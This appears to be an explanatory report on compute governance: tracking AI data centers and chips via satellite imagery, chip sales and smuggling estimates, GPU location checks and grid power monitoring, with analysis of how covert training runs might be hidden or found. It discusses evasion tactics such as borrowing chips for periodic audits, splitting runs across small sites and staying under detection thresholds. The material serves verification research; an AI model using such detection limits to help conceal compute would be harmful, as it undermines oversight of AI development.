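In late 2024 the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type and their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists agrees in its guide that the chips can't be seen, but considers images valuable as an independent check on other sources. Evidence since then supports Heim and Pilz on the type of chip. They were too pessimistic about power, at least where the cooling is outdoors and an analyst can combine images with other evidence. Even then, images show how much power a site could use rather than how much it is using, since an analyst can count fans, for example, but cannot see how fast they are turning.

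The guide's main example is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024, that work had started, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed ground along the edge of the site. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundation were still bare earth, and the structures were only nearing completion in August. The guide notes that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish only the initial phase, in December 2026.

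This sort of check helps guard estimates of a country's compute against exaggeration, which may be more common than concealment. Companies have reasons to overstate their progress, since announcements attract customers and investors. Images can also reveal a change of plan. In May 2026, Epoch saw that Microsoft had regraded part of its Wisconsin site to replace the original design with one for nine buildings.

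Images can also help to interpret a utility's figures. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility published an aerial image that marked the location of a planned 150-megawatt substation. A third substation of about the same size later appeared, and the guide inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the amount the utility had announced. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

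Thermal images from space may eventually help show whether a building is in use. A British company, SatVu, launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026. According to the guide, the satellite's resolution of 3.5 meters should be enough to pick out warm roofs and cooling equipment, but this is a subject for future research.

### What the method misses

Epoch launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide. It now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute. It calculates this share by dividing the compute it has found at data centers by an estimate of all the AI compute that chip companies have sold. Both numbers are uncertain, so the estimate has a wide interval of 30% to 79%.

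Most of the compute that Epoch hasn't counted is probably in ordinary data centers. Epoch mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and it notes that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. These smaller sites get less news coverage, so a company could also hide compute among them.

Some large sites are hard to measure even when their locations are known. Epoch's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, so Epoch relied on generator permits at New Carlisle. Such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips without visible fans, so a lack of fans is weak evidence that a building holds no AI chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips need more power in the same space.

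The images also don't show who is using a site. The contracts between AI companies and the cloud companies they rent from are often secret, and two AI companies could share a building with no visible sign of it. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns it, and describes OpenAI as a "likely" user of Microsoft's site in Wisconsin.

These problems are worse in China, where even published estimates of total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis report. They write that the biggest tenant, ByteDance, files no annual report with American regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most primary sources are in Chinese. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity and rents nearly all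 of that space, so its name would rarely appear as the owner of a building.

Everlyn and colleagues counted China's data centers building by building and found more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. The Chinese total covers more than 1,000 facilities that average around 24 megawatts each, far smaller than the sites that Epoch measures best. The count is hard for others to check because SemiAnalysis sells the full data to clients. It also includes data centers for ordinary computing, and many Chinese halls are partly empty, so the 24 gigawatts cannot be converted into H100-equivalents the way Epoch does for a single AI site. Chinese companies routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year, so analysts have less time to notice the construction.

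## Counting the world's AI chips

Satellite images often miss AI chips in small or ordinary-looking data centers, but an estimate of all the AI chips ever made includes them. Analysts can trace chips from the few factories that make them toward the buyers without knowing where any of the data centers are.

### Few companies can make the chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few other companies design nearly all frontier AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors. It prints their circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package. No other company can do this at a similar scale, according to *How to Catch a GPU*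 (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI treaties.

A secret project that wanted a hundred thousand advanced chips would therefore have to get them, directly or through others, from companies that keep track of what they make. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. Because the supply chain is short, an analyst who doubts a designer's sales figures can also check them against memory sales, since each model of chip uses a known amount of memory.

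### From sales to owners

The simplest way to estimate how many chips a company has sold is to divide its revenue by the price. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, with at least 136,000 GPUs in it, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). So:

$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 ≈ $34,000 per GPU

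At that price, a billion dollars of revenue means about 29,000 GPUs. For the chips in a criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, Epoch estimates a total of about 80,000 for $2.5 billion, or $31,000 each. A billion dollars would buy 32,000 at that price. The two orders contained different mixes of old and new models, so an analyst who knows the revenue but not the mix can easily be wrong by several percent.

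Google and Amazon keep many of the chips they design, so those chips have no sale price. To count them, analysts have to rely on suppliers' output and company statements. Amazon, for example, said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle.

The next step is to divide the total among the chips' owners, who may not be the ones using them. The largest buyers are public companies that report their spending on equipment, and many of them announce big orders. For other buyers, an analyst may know only which country the chips went to.

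### The chips nobody can place

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's database of chip owners for their accounts:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| All frontier AI chips | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 |

The last two rows add up to the 4.5 million chips that Epoch has not traced to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They reach this number by judgment rather than calculation.

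These units, though called chips, are probably H100-equivalents. In its April report, Epoch describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 22 million. The number for China also fits, since Epoch puts 282,000 H100-equivalents at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.13 million.

A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. To reach it, one operator would have to own every unexplained chip and run them all together. More likely, the chips belong to many owners who had no reason to announce them, such as a bank with 500 or a university with 50. Others may be broken or still in a warehouse. The number of unexplained chips could be the same even if no hidden cluster existed.

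The limit is also too high to rule out a secret site as large as the biggest known ones. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents, built with Blackwell chips, would need around 830 megawatts of IT power. The best reason to doubt that one exists is that it would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even a tenth as much in one place would be difficult.

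If the total is 5% too low, another million chips are unaccounted for, and the limit doubles. The limit also applies only to chips without a known owner. A company could run a covert project on chips it is known to have, and the Chinese government could use some of the 1.12 million already attributed to China.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

Smuggling may explain much of the missing million. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, and the top of the range more than half. Most of these chips are probably already in the 20.2 million, because Nvidia sold them, but they are counted under companies outside China.

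On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules.

Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of that compute. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. In the other case, Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

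Epoch then adjusts for allegations that are wrong and for smuggling that nobody noticed. Its median assumptions are that the reports are 80% accurate and cover a quarter of the trade:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch's own median from this method is lower, at about 530,000, because Epoch also allows for the possibility that some chips in each case may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly says that $510 million of servers arrived there, but other passages suggest that at least half of the chips did, so Epoch uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers that reached China. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

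The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch bases it partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and reasons that catching one smuggler often exposes earlier shipments. It considers rates from 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper limit as 60%. The calculation above would give 2.3 million at a 10% rate and 280,000 at 80%.

The second method starts with the sellers in China. Selling banned chips isn't illegal there, so dealers can advertise, and in 2024 reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found dozens of them. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year, who each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. With the geometric mean of each range, the calculation is roughly:

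75 dealers × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

Epoch's final estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips. For 2025 it allows for a few much larger dealers, after the *Financial Times* reported that one had sold almost $400 million of hardware. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch combines the two methods and gives more weight to the first, but the combined median is still closer to the second method's because both distributions include some very high values, which raise the median when Epoch averages them.

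The two results are reassuringly close, though both sets of evidence may include some of the same chips. Earlier estimates offer less independent support than they seem to. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk calculated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but he started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch based much of its dealer model on the same work.

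Little of this suggests a single large cluster. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. The buyers in the Supermicro case may have been larger. But if one operator had collected all 660,000 H100-equivalents, that operator would have eight times the estimated compute of Huawei's campus at Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found nothing close to that size.

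### Trackers and location checks

The US government has reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, either in the packaging or inside the servers, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation. Officials have not confirmed the program. Smugglers seem to know about it, since court papers in one case describe a conspirator telling an accomplice to check a shipment for trackers. Trackers can help investigators follow suspicious orders, but a few of them in selected shipments can't be used to count the world's AI chips.

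Nvidia has developed software that could cover far more chips. It measures how long a GPU takes to answer one of Nvidia's servers and infers the country or region from the delay, as described in Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. If a GPU answers over fiber within 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

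10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A slow response is much weaker evidence, because a busy network or an indirect route can also cause a delay. The check is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding one that has gone missing. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and then Nvidia learns only that it has stopped responding.

The software was voluntary at first, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* identified as a weakness. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to register with its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent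 out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if all of them were as fast as a GB200, they would make up little more than 1% of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's accounts. The requirement should raise that share, and dealers have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin he would adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval to buy GPUs (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

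Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to check that their chips are still there, but such visits don't always work. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch still includes the 2,400 chips in its list of smuggling cases.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported chips to have a way to reveal illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose among methods that include location checks and audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,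 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill describes audits as "periodic" and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrived. For example, a company with 50,000 missing GPUs could borrow some for the day of the audit. Rehman has no legal training, but this argument doesn't require it.

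Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. Epoch's estimate leaves out these rented chips. US rules generally allowed this until recently, but a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). License applications should give the US government a better record of who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

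### Huawei's own chips

Chinese chips are the least certain part of a world count. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, manufactures Ascend processors. Chips that Huawei sells to other Chinese companies or uses itself don't appear in foreign companies' accounts. Huawei isn't publicly traded and doesn't publish how many chips it makes.

At 0.76 of an H100 each, the Ascend 910C chips that Cottier and Bye think Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 come to:

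907,000 × 0.76 ≈ 690,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei's estimated chip sales amount to about as much compute as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. If Huawei actually sold 50% more than estimated, China would have another 345,000 H100-equivalents that wouldn't appear in Nvidia's sales records. The limit of about a million unexplained chips therefore doesn't cover a cluster built from Huawei chips that nobody outside China has counted.

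Analysts can still estimate the most AI chips Huawei could make from the manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory the chips require. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so Huawei's supplier SMIC has had to use older equipment. This method will become less reliable as Chinese companies make more of their own equipment and memory.

### Combining chip counts with satellite images

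The Megaspeed case would have been very hard to discover from satellite images. If the company moved 50,000 GPUs out of its data centers, the buildings and their cooling equipment would look the same. Comparing imports with an inventory revealed the discrepancy. Sales records also show the model of chip, which satellite images can't, and they include chips in buildings too small for anyone to have examined.

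However, a sales record doesn't show whether a chip is in use, and the buyer's address may be a front company's office. Images can show where a large site is and often whether its fans are turning. Images also give earlier warning. Land clearing at New Carlisle was visible about two years before the site reached a gigawatt, while a chip usually goes into service about three months after it is sold.

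Images are most useful for counting the Chinese chips that foreign sales records leave out. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so a large cluster of them needs more cooling to provide the same compute. At the ratio of compute to power that Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger, a million H100-equivalents would require about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power, compared with 0.83 gigawatts for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

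## How detection weakens as sites get smaller

A covert project might not need one of the world's largest sites, and smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten considered what outsiders could detect at sites with 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They concluded that sites with about 10,000 or more are mostly detectable if the operator doesn't try to hide them. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of what the largest sites use.

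### From cooling towers to ordinary air conditioners

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plants | The biggest factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
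| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | Millions of mid-size businesses |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been the largest in the world in August 2024, and analysts can find and measure it much as they would a gigawatt site. The computers at a site with 10,000 fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, but the cooling equipment is still conspicuous. In a US government survey, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual. Some designs, such as Amazon's standard building, don't have these towers.

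A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses the kind of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper pictures from an aircraft would not help much, because nothing on the outside is distinctive.

The electricity signal also weakens as sites get smaller. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing. A utility will notice a 10-megawatt customer, but it can't tell from the load alone that the customer is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount, and the United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many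 ordinary businesses.

Checking both a building's appearance and its power use helps, because one may seem normal when the other is suspicious. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator is actively hiding it, although they expect sites near the upper end of that range to be difficult to conceal.

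Their limit is on power rather than computing, and the amount of computing that fits under 10 megawatts is growing. With Blackwell chips, 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, 10 megawatts will support 100,000 H100-equivalents in about four and a half years.

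### Clymer's satellite classifier

The 10-megawatt limit depends heavily on one piece of open research, a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. A program that could find half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so this program's limit could be anywhere in that range, and a better program's could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the program found, so its perfect score above 10 megawatts could also be based on only a few sites.

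The result also doesn't show how well the program would search a whole country. That depends on how often it mistakes a warehouse or factory for a data center, because even a low error rate would produce a very long list of false leads among millions of buildings. The test used ordinary data centers, so it is weak evidence of how well the program would find sites that someone has tried to disguise. However, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in open research.

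### Training one model at many sites

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. This is difficult with ordinary training because the chips work on different pieces of data and must combine their corrections to the model after every batch, and the corrections are about as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over typical home internet connections would take 5,000 years, with each exchange taking about eight days.

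Distributed training makes the exchanges less frequent. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each group of chips has its own full copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps. The groups then exchange and merge their changes, and all continue from the merged model. This can reduce communication 500-fold with a small loss of quality.

The loss grows with the number of groups, though. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site. Each group also needs enough memory for the whole model, which is a serious problem for very small groups.

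Large companies have a commercial reason to develop methods for training a model across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that few places can supply several gigawatts, so a company may prefer to build near several power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Each of those sites would still be easy to see.

Smaller companies are trying to train models on computers scattered across the internet. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way. Its computers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then took seven minutes to exchange results. The run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and by late 2025 even the largest such projects had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. Their compute had grown 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models,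 but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. It thought the internet could handle much larger runs and that getting enough chips was the harder problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical detectability of frontier training "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps scaling. That may be true, but a run divided among small sites still needs chips and electricity. It also gives investigators more sites to find, any one of which could expose the whole project.

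### Finding small sites from their electricity use

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) of the Canary Institute asks whether a government could find these small sites from its own country's electricity data. Parshall calls each group of chips an island. The smallest island in the study has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would allow to go unregistered.

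A server with H100s has a rated power of about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, and typically draws 80% of that. Parshall adds 60% for cooling:

16 × 1.28 kW × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the island uses about as much as 20 homes. That load would be obvious on a residential meter but less remarkable on a commercial one, since about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Its steadiness is more revealing, because an island runs around the clock, while a typical business averages about half of its peak demand.

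Parshall checked how many ordinary buildings are that steady. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. At that rate, about 3,700 of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size would be as steady. A national computer model of building energy use gives fewer than ten. Inspectors could visit all of them in either case. However, the sample left out buildings that averaged less than 50 kilowatts, which is nearly twice the load of the smallest island, so it doesn't directly show how well the method would work on a 16-chip island with its own meter.

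A shared meter also can't separate an island's power use from a much larger customer's. Parshall assumes that the extra load would go unnoticed if the customer's average load were at least five times the island's. By that standard, about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip island, so the government would have to inspect some of them at random.

The number of inspections depends on how many islands there are to find. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would need 131 islands of 16 chips. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the share of sites to inspect is:

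1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 2.26%

2.26% × 235,000 ≈ 5,300 inspections over two years

That is about 2,650 a year. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety, carries out about 30,000. Parshall's results for other runs are as follows:

| Training run | Inspections a year, 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands | Island size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
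| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 | 8,239 | 329 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 | 1,627 | 329 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 | 181 | 77 | 804 |

The largest runs are the easiest to catch, because they need more islands and inspectors have to find only one. Larger islands are also easier to find, because fewer customers use enough power to mask them. A run of 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, is difficult to catch if inspectors don't know what size of island to look for. Catching it would take a third more inspections than OSHA makes.

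These numbers hold only if an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors found them only half the time, most of the numbers would double. The numbers also depend on electricity data always revealing an island that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tried a very simple check, which looked for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use, and it missed 17–26% of the islands. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of inspections again. Better checks should miss fewer islands, but nobody has yet measured how well they would work across a whole country.

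Faster sensors could help, because the power draw of a group of chips rises and falls with each training step. Parshall added recorded power use from real AI jobs to measurements from the Caltech campus grid, and a detector often found the pattern close to the load. But the detector was set to allow about one false alarm a day. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to neighborhoods, so monitoring them all at that rate would produce about six million false alarms a month.

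The table also assumes that each island has as much memory as it needs. With the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s normally have, each island would have to train a smaller model for longer to get the same performance. A run equivalent to 10^27 FLOP would then require 33,838 islands instead of 1,313, or more than half a million chips. That is more than five times as many chips as the largest site had in August 2024, so very small islands are a poor way to train a frontier model.

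People might reveal the project before an inspector finds it. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip island needs about one hands-on repair a year, and every additional site brings in electricians, building staff and others who may ask questions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip to remain useful when a developer splits its work among small clusters.

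The biggest limitation is that this method is for a government monitoring its own territory. A rival state is unlikely to hand over its electricity data, and the data might be false if it did, whereas satellites don't need its cooperation. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid.

### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

Utilities already look for hidden loads of about this size. Sacramento's utility, for example, gave police lists of homes that averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what a 16-chip island uses. The closest precedent for searching an entire grid comes from British Columbia, where indoor cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s:

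850,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 97 MW

Parshall estimates that this electricity went to around 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each feeder line with the total on its customers' meters. A gap suggested that someone on the line was stealing power. By the end of 2015, BC Hydro had about 9,100 measurement points, many of them devices already on the grid. It credits its smart-meter program with cutting theft by more than 80%.

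This is good evidence that a utility can find small loads scattered across a large territory once it has a reason to look. It is weaker evidence that comparing feeder lines with customer meters works, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro added most of the equipment for that comparison in 2015. The number of sites is also uncertain, because it comes from police records of how many lamps growers used. Counting their fans and air conditioners too would reduce it to between 1,200 and 1,700. Parshall says that AI produced the appendices, which contain most of these details.

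More importantly, the comparison can reveal only electricity that nobody pays for. An AI project that paid its bills would leave no gap, whether it had its own meter or shared a larger customer's. The case also shows how much power can go missing before a utility has the equipment to detect it. Growers were using about 97 megawatts, yet BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010.

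### Repeating a large run slowly

How big would a single site have to be to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, if it could take two years? That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in its published findings, and about 60% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining. Parshall assumes a run of 740 days at 40% utilization:

10^27 FLOP ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 63.9 million s) ≈ 19,800 H100s

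With cooling, the chips would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips could do the same computation in 12 days, but an operator willing to take longer could do it with about a thirtieth of the power. The chips for the slower run would be a small part of the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could not trace.

A site far below a gigawatt could therefore repeat a large training run. It would still be above the 10-megawatt limit, and Parshall estimates that only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask it behind their own meters. But it would have 19,800 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the operator is hiding it.

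The 32 megawatts covers one successful run, but final runs are only a small part of the compute that companies such as OpenAI use for research and development. A covert project that had to develop its own methods would need many more chips or much more time. One that copied a known method could avoid some of this extra computing, but the leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

Such a project would also fall behind while it was training. Compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so at that rate the largest runs would be 25 times bigger by the time a two-year run finished. Waiting can even be faster than starting now, because a later run can use better chips, better methods and more money. The longest run worth starting depends on how quickly these three improve. With recent annual growth rates of 1.37 times for computing per dollar, 3 times for methods and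 3.5 times for spending, the formula gives:

1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

Epoch AI gives a longer limit of about nine months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about 107,000 H100s and 175 megawatts over 4.5 months, or about 53,000 H100s and 87 megawatts over nine months. Both sites would be much larger than the slow site, and the 175-megawatt one would be about as visible as the big data centers that analysts already track. A secret project therefore has to be fairly large to keep up with the frontier.

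A slow run makes more sense if AI development elsewhere has stopped or slowed. Parshall's two-year figure comes from the same formula, using the much lower growth rates that might apply under a treaty restricting AI development. Falling behind also matters less to an operator that wants a particular ability and doesn't care whether someone else has a better model.

For that operator, better methods make hiding easier over time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, in a year it would take 6,600 H100s and 11 megawatts over two years to match what 10^27 FLOP can achieve today. A year later it would take 2,200 H100s and 3.6 megawatts, slightly more than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

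## What visible sites tell intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency can collect more information than Epoch AI. It has better satellites and can intercept communications, methods that analysts call national technical means because they don't need the consent of the state being observed. It can also recruit spies. But its government will ask harder questions: how much compute a rival has, how much it will have in two years, who uses it, what they use it for, and what they have achieved. Satellites and sales records are most useful for the first question and less useful for each one after it.

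### How much compute a rival has and will have

Even the present total for a whole country is uncertain. Adding Epoch's range for smuggled chips to the 1.13 million H100-equivalents that China had imported legally or made gives:

1.13 million + 0.29 million ≈ 1.4 million

1.13 million + 1.6 million ≈ 2.7 million

The top of the range is nearly twice the bottom, even if the estimate of legal and domestic chips is exactly right. An agency that reads smugglers' messages could presumably narrow the range.

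For compute two years from now, the best evidence is construction. In intelligence work, strategic warning means notice of a threat early enough for a government to change its plans, while tactical warning comes when an attack is about to start. A gigawatt site gives strategic warning because it takes one to several years to build. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes this to Bloomberg, whose sources are anonymous, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. At the ratio of compute to power that Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's Horinger campus, a gigawatt would support:

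1,000 MW × 81,000 ÷ 170 MW ≈ 480,000 H100-equivalents

That is six times Horinger's compute but less than half of what Stargate Abilene has now. Newer Huawei chips should raise the number, but it would be lower if the gigawatt refers to facility power. An agency that doubts the report has about a year to look for buildings and cooling towers at Ulanqab.

However, agencies can learn only about a site's capacity from its construction. A developer that discovers a better training method can use it on chips that are already running, without building anything. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's about every ten hours, so a government might know about a site two years in advance and still have no warning of the most important run. Better methods also increase what a site can do while it is being built. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a site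 that takes two years to build will be able to do what would have required a site nine times as large when work began.

### Who uses it, for what, and with what results

A site's location can mislead an agency about who has the chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes a report that smugglers had Nvidia chips installed in data centers in countries that allowed their sale, then dismantled the equipment after it passed inspection and shipped it to China for DeepSeek. An agency that counted those chips by looking at the original buildings would have put them in the wrong country.

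In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a cluster at its data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, and would not say how the government got its information. Satellite images can't show which company's chips are in a building, so the information probably came at least partly from people, documents or intercepted messages.

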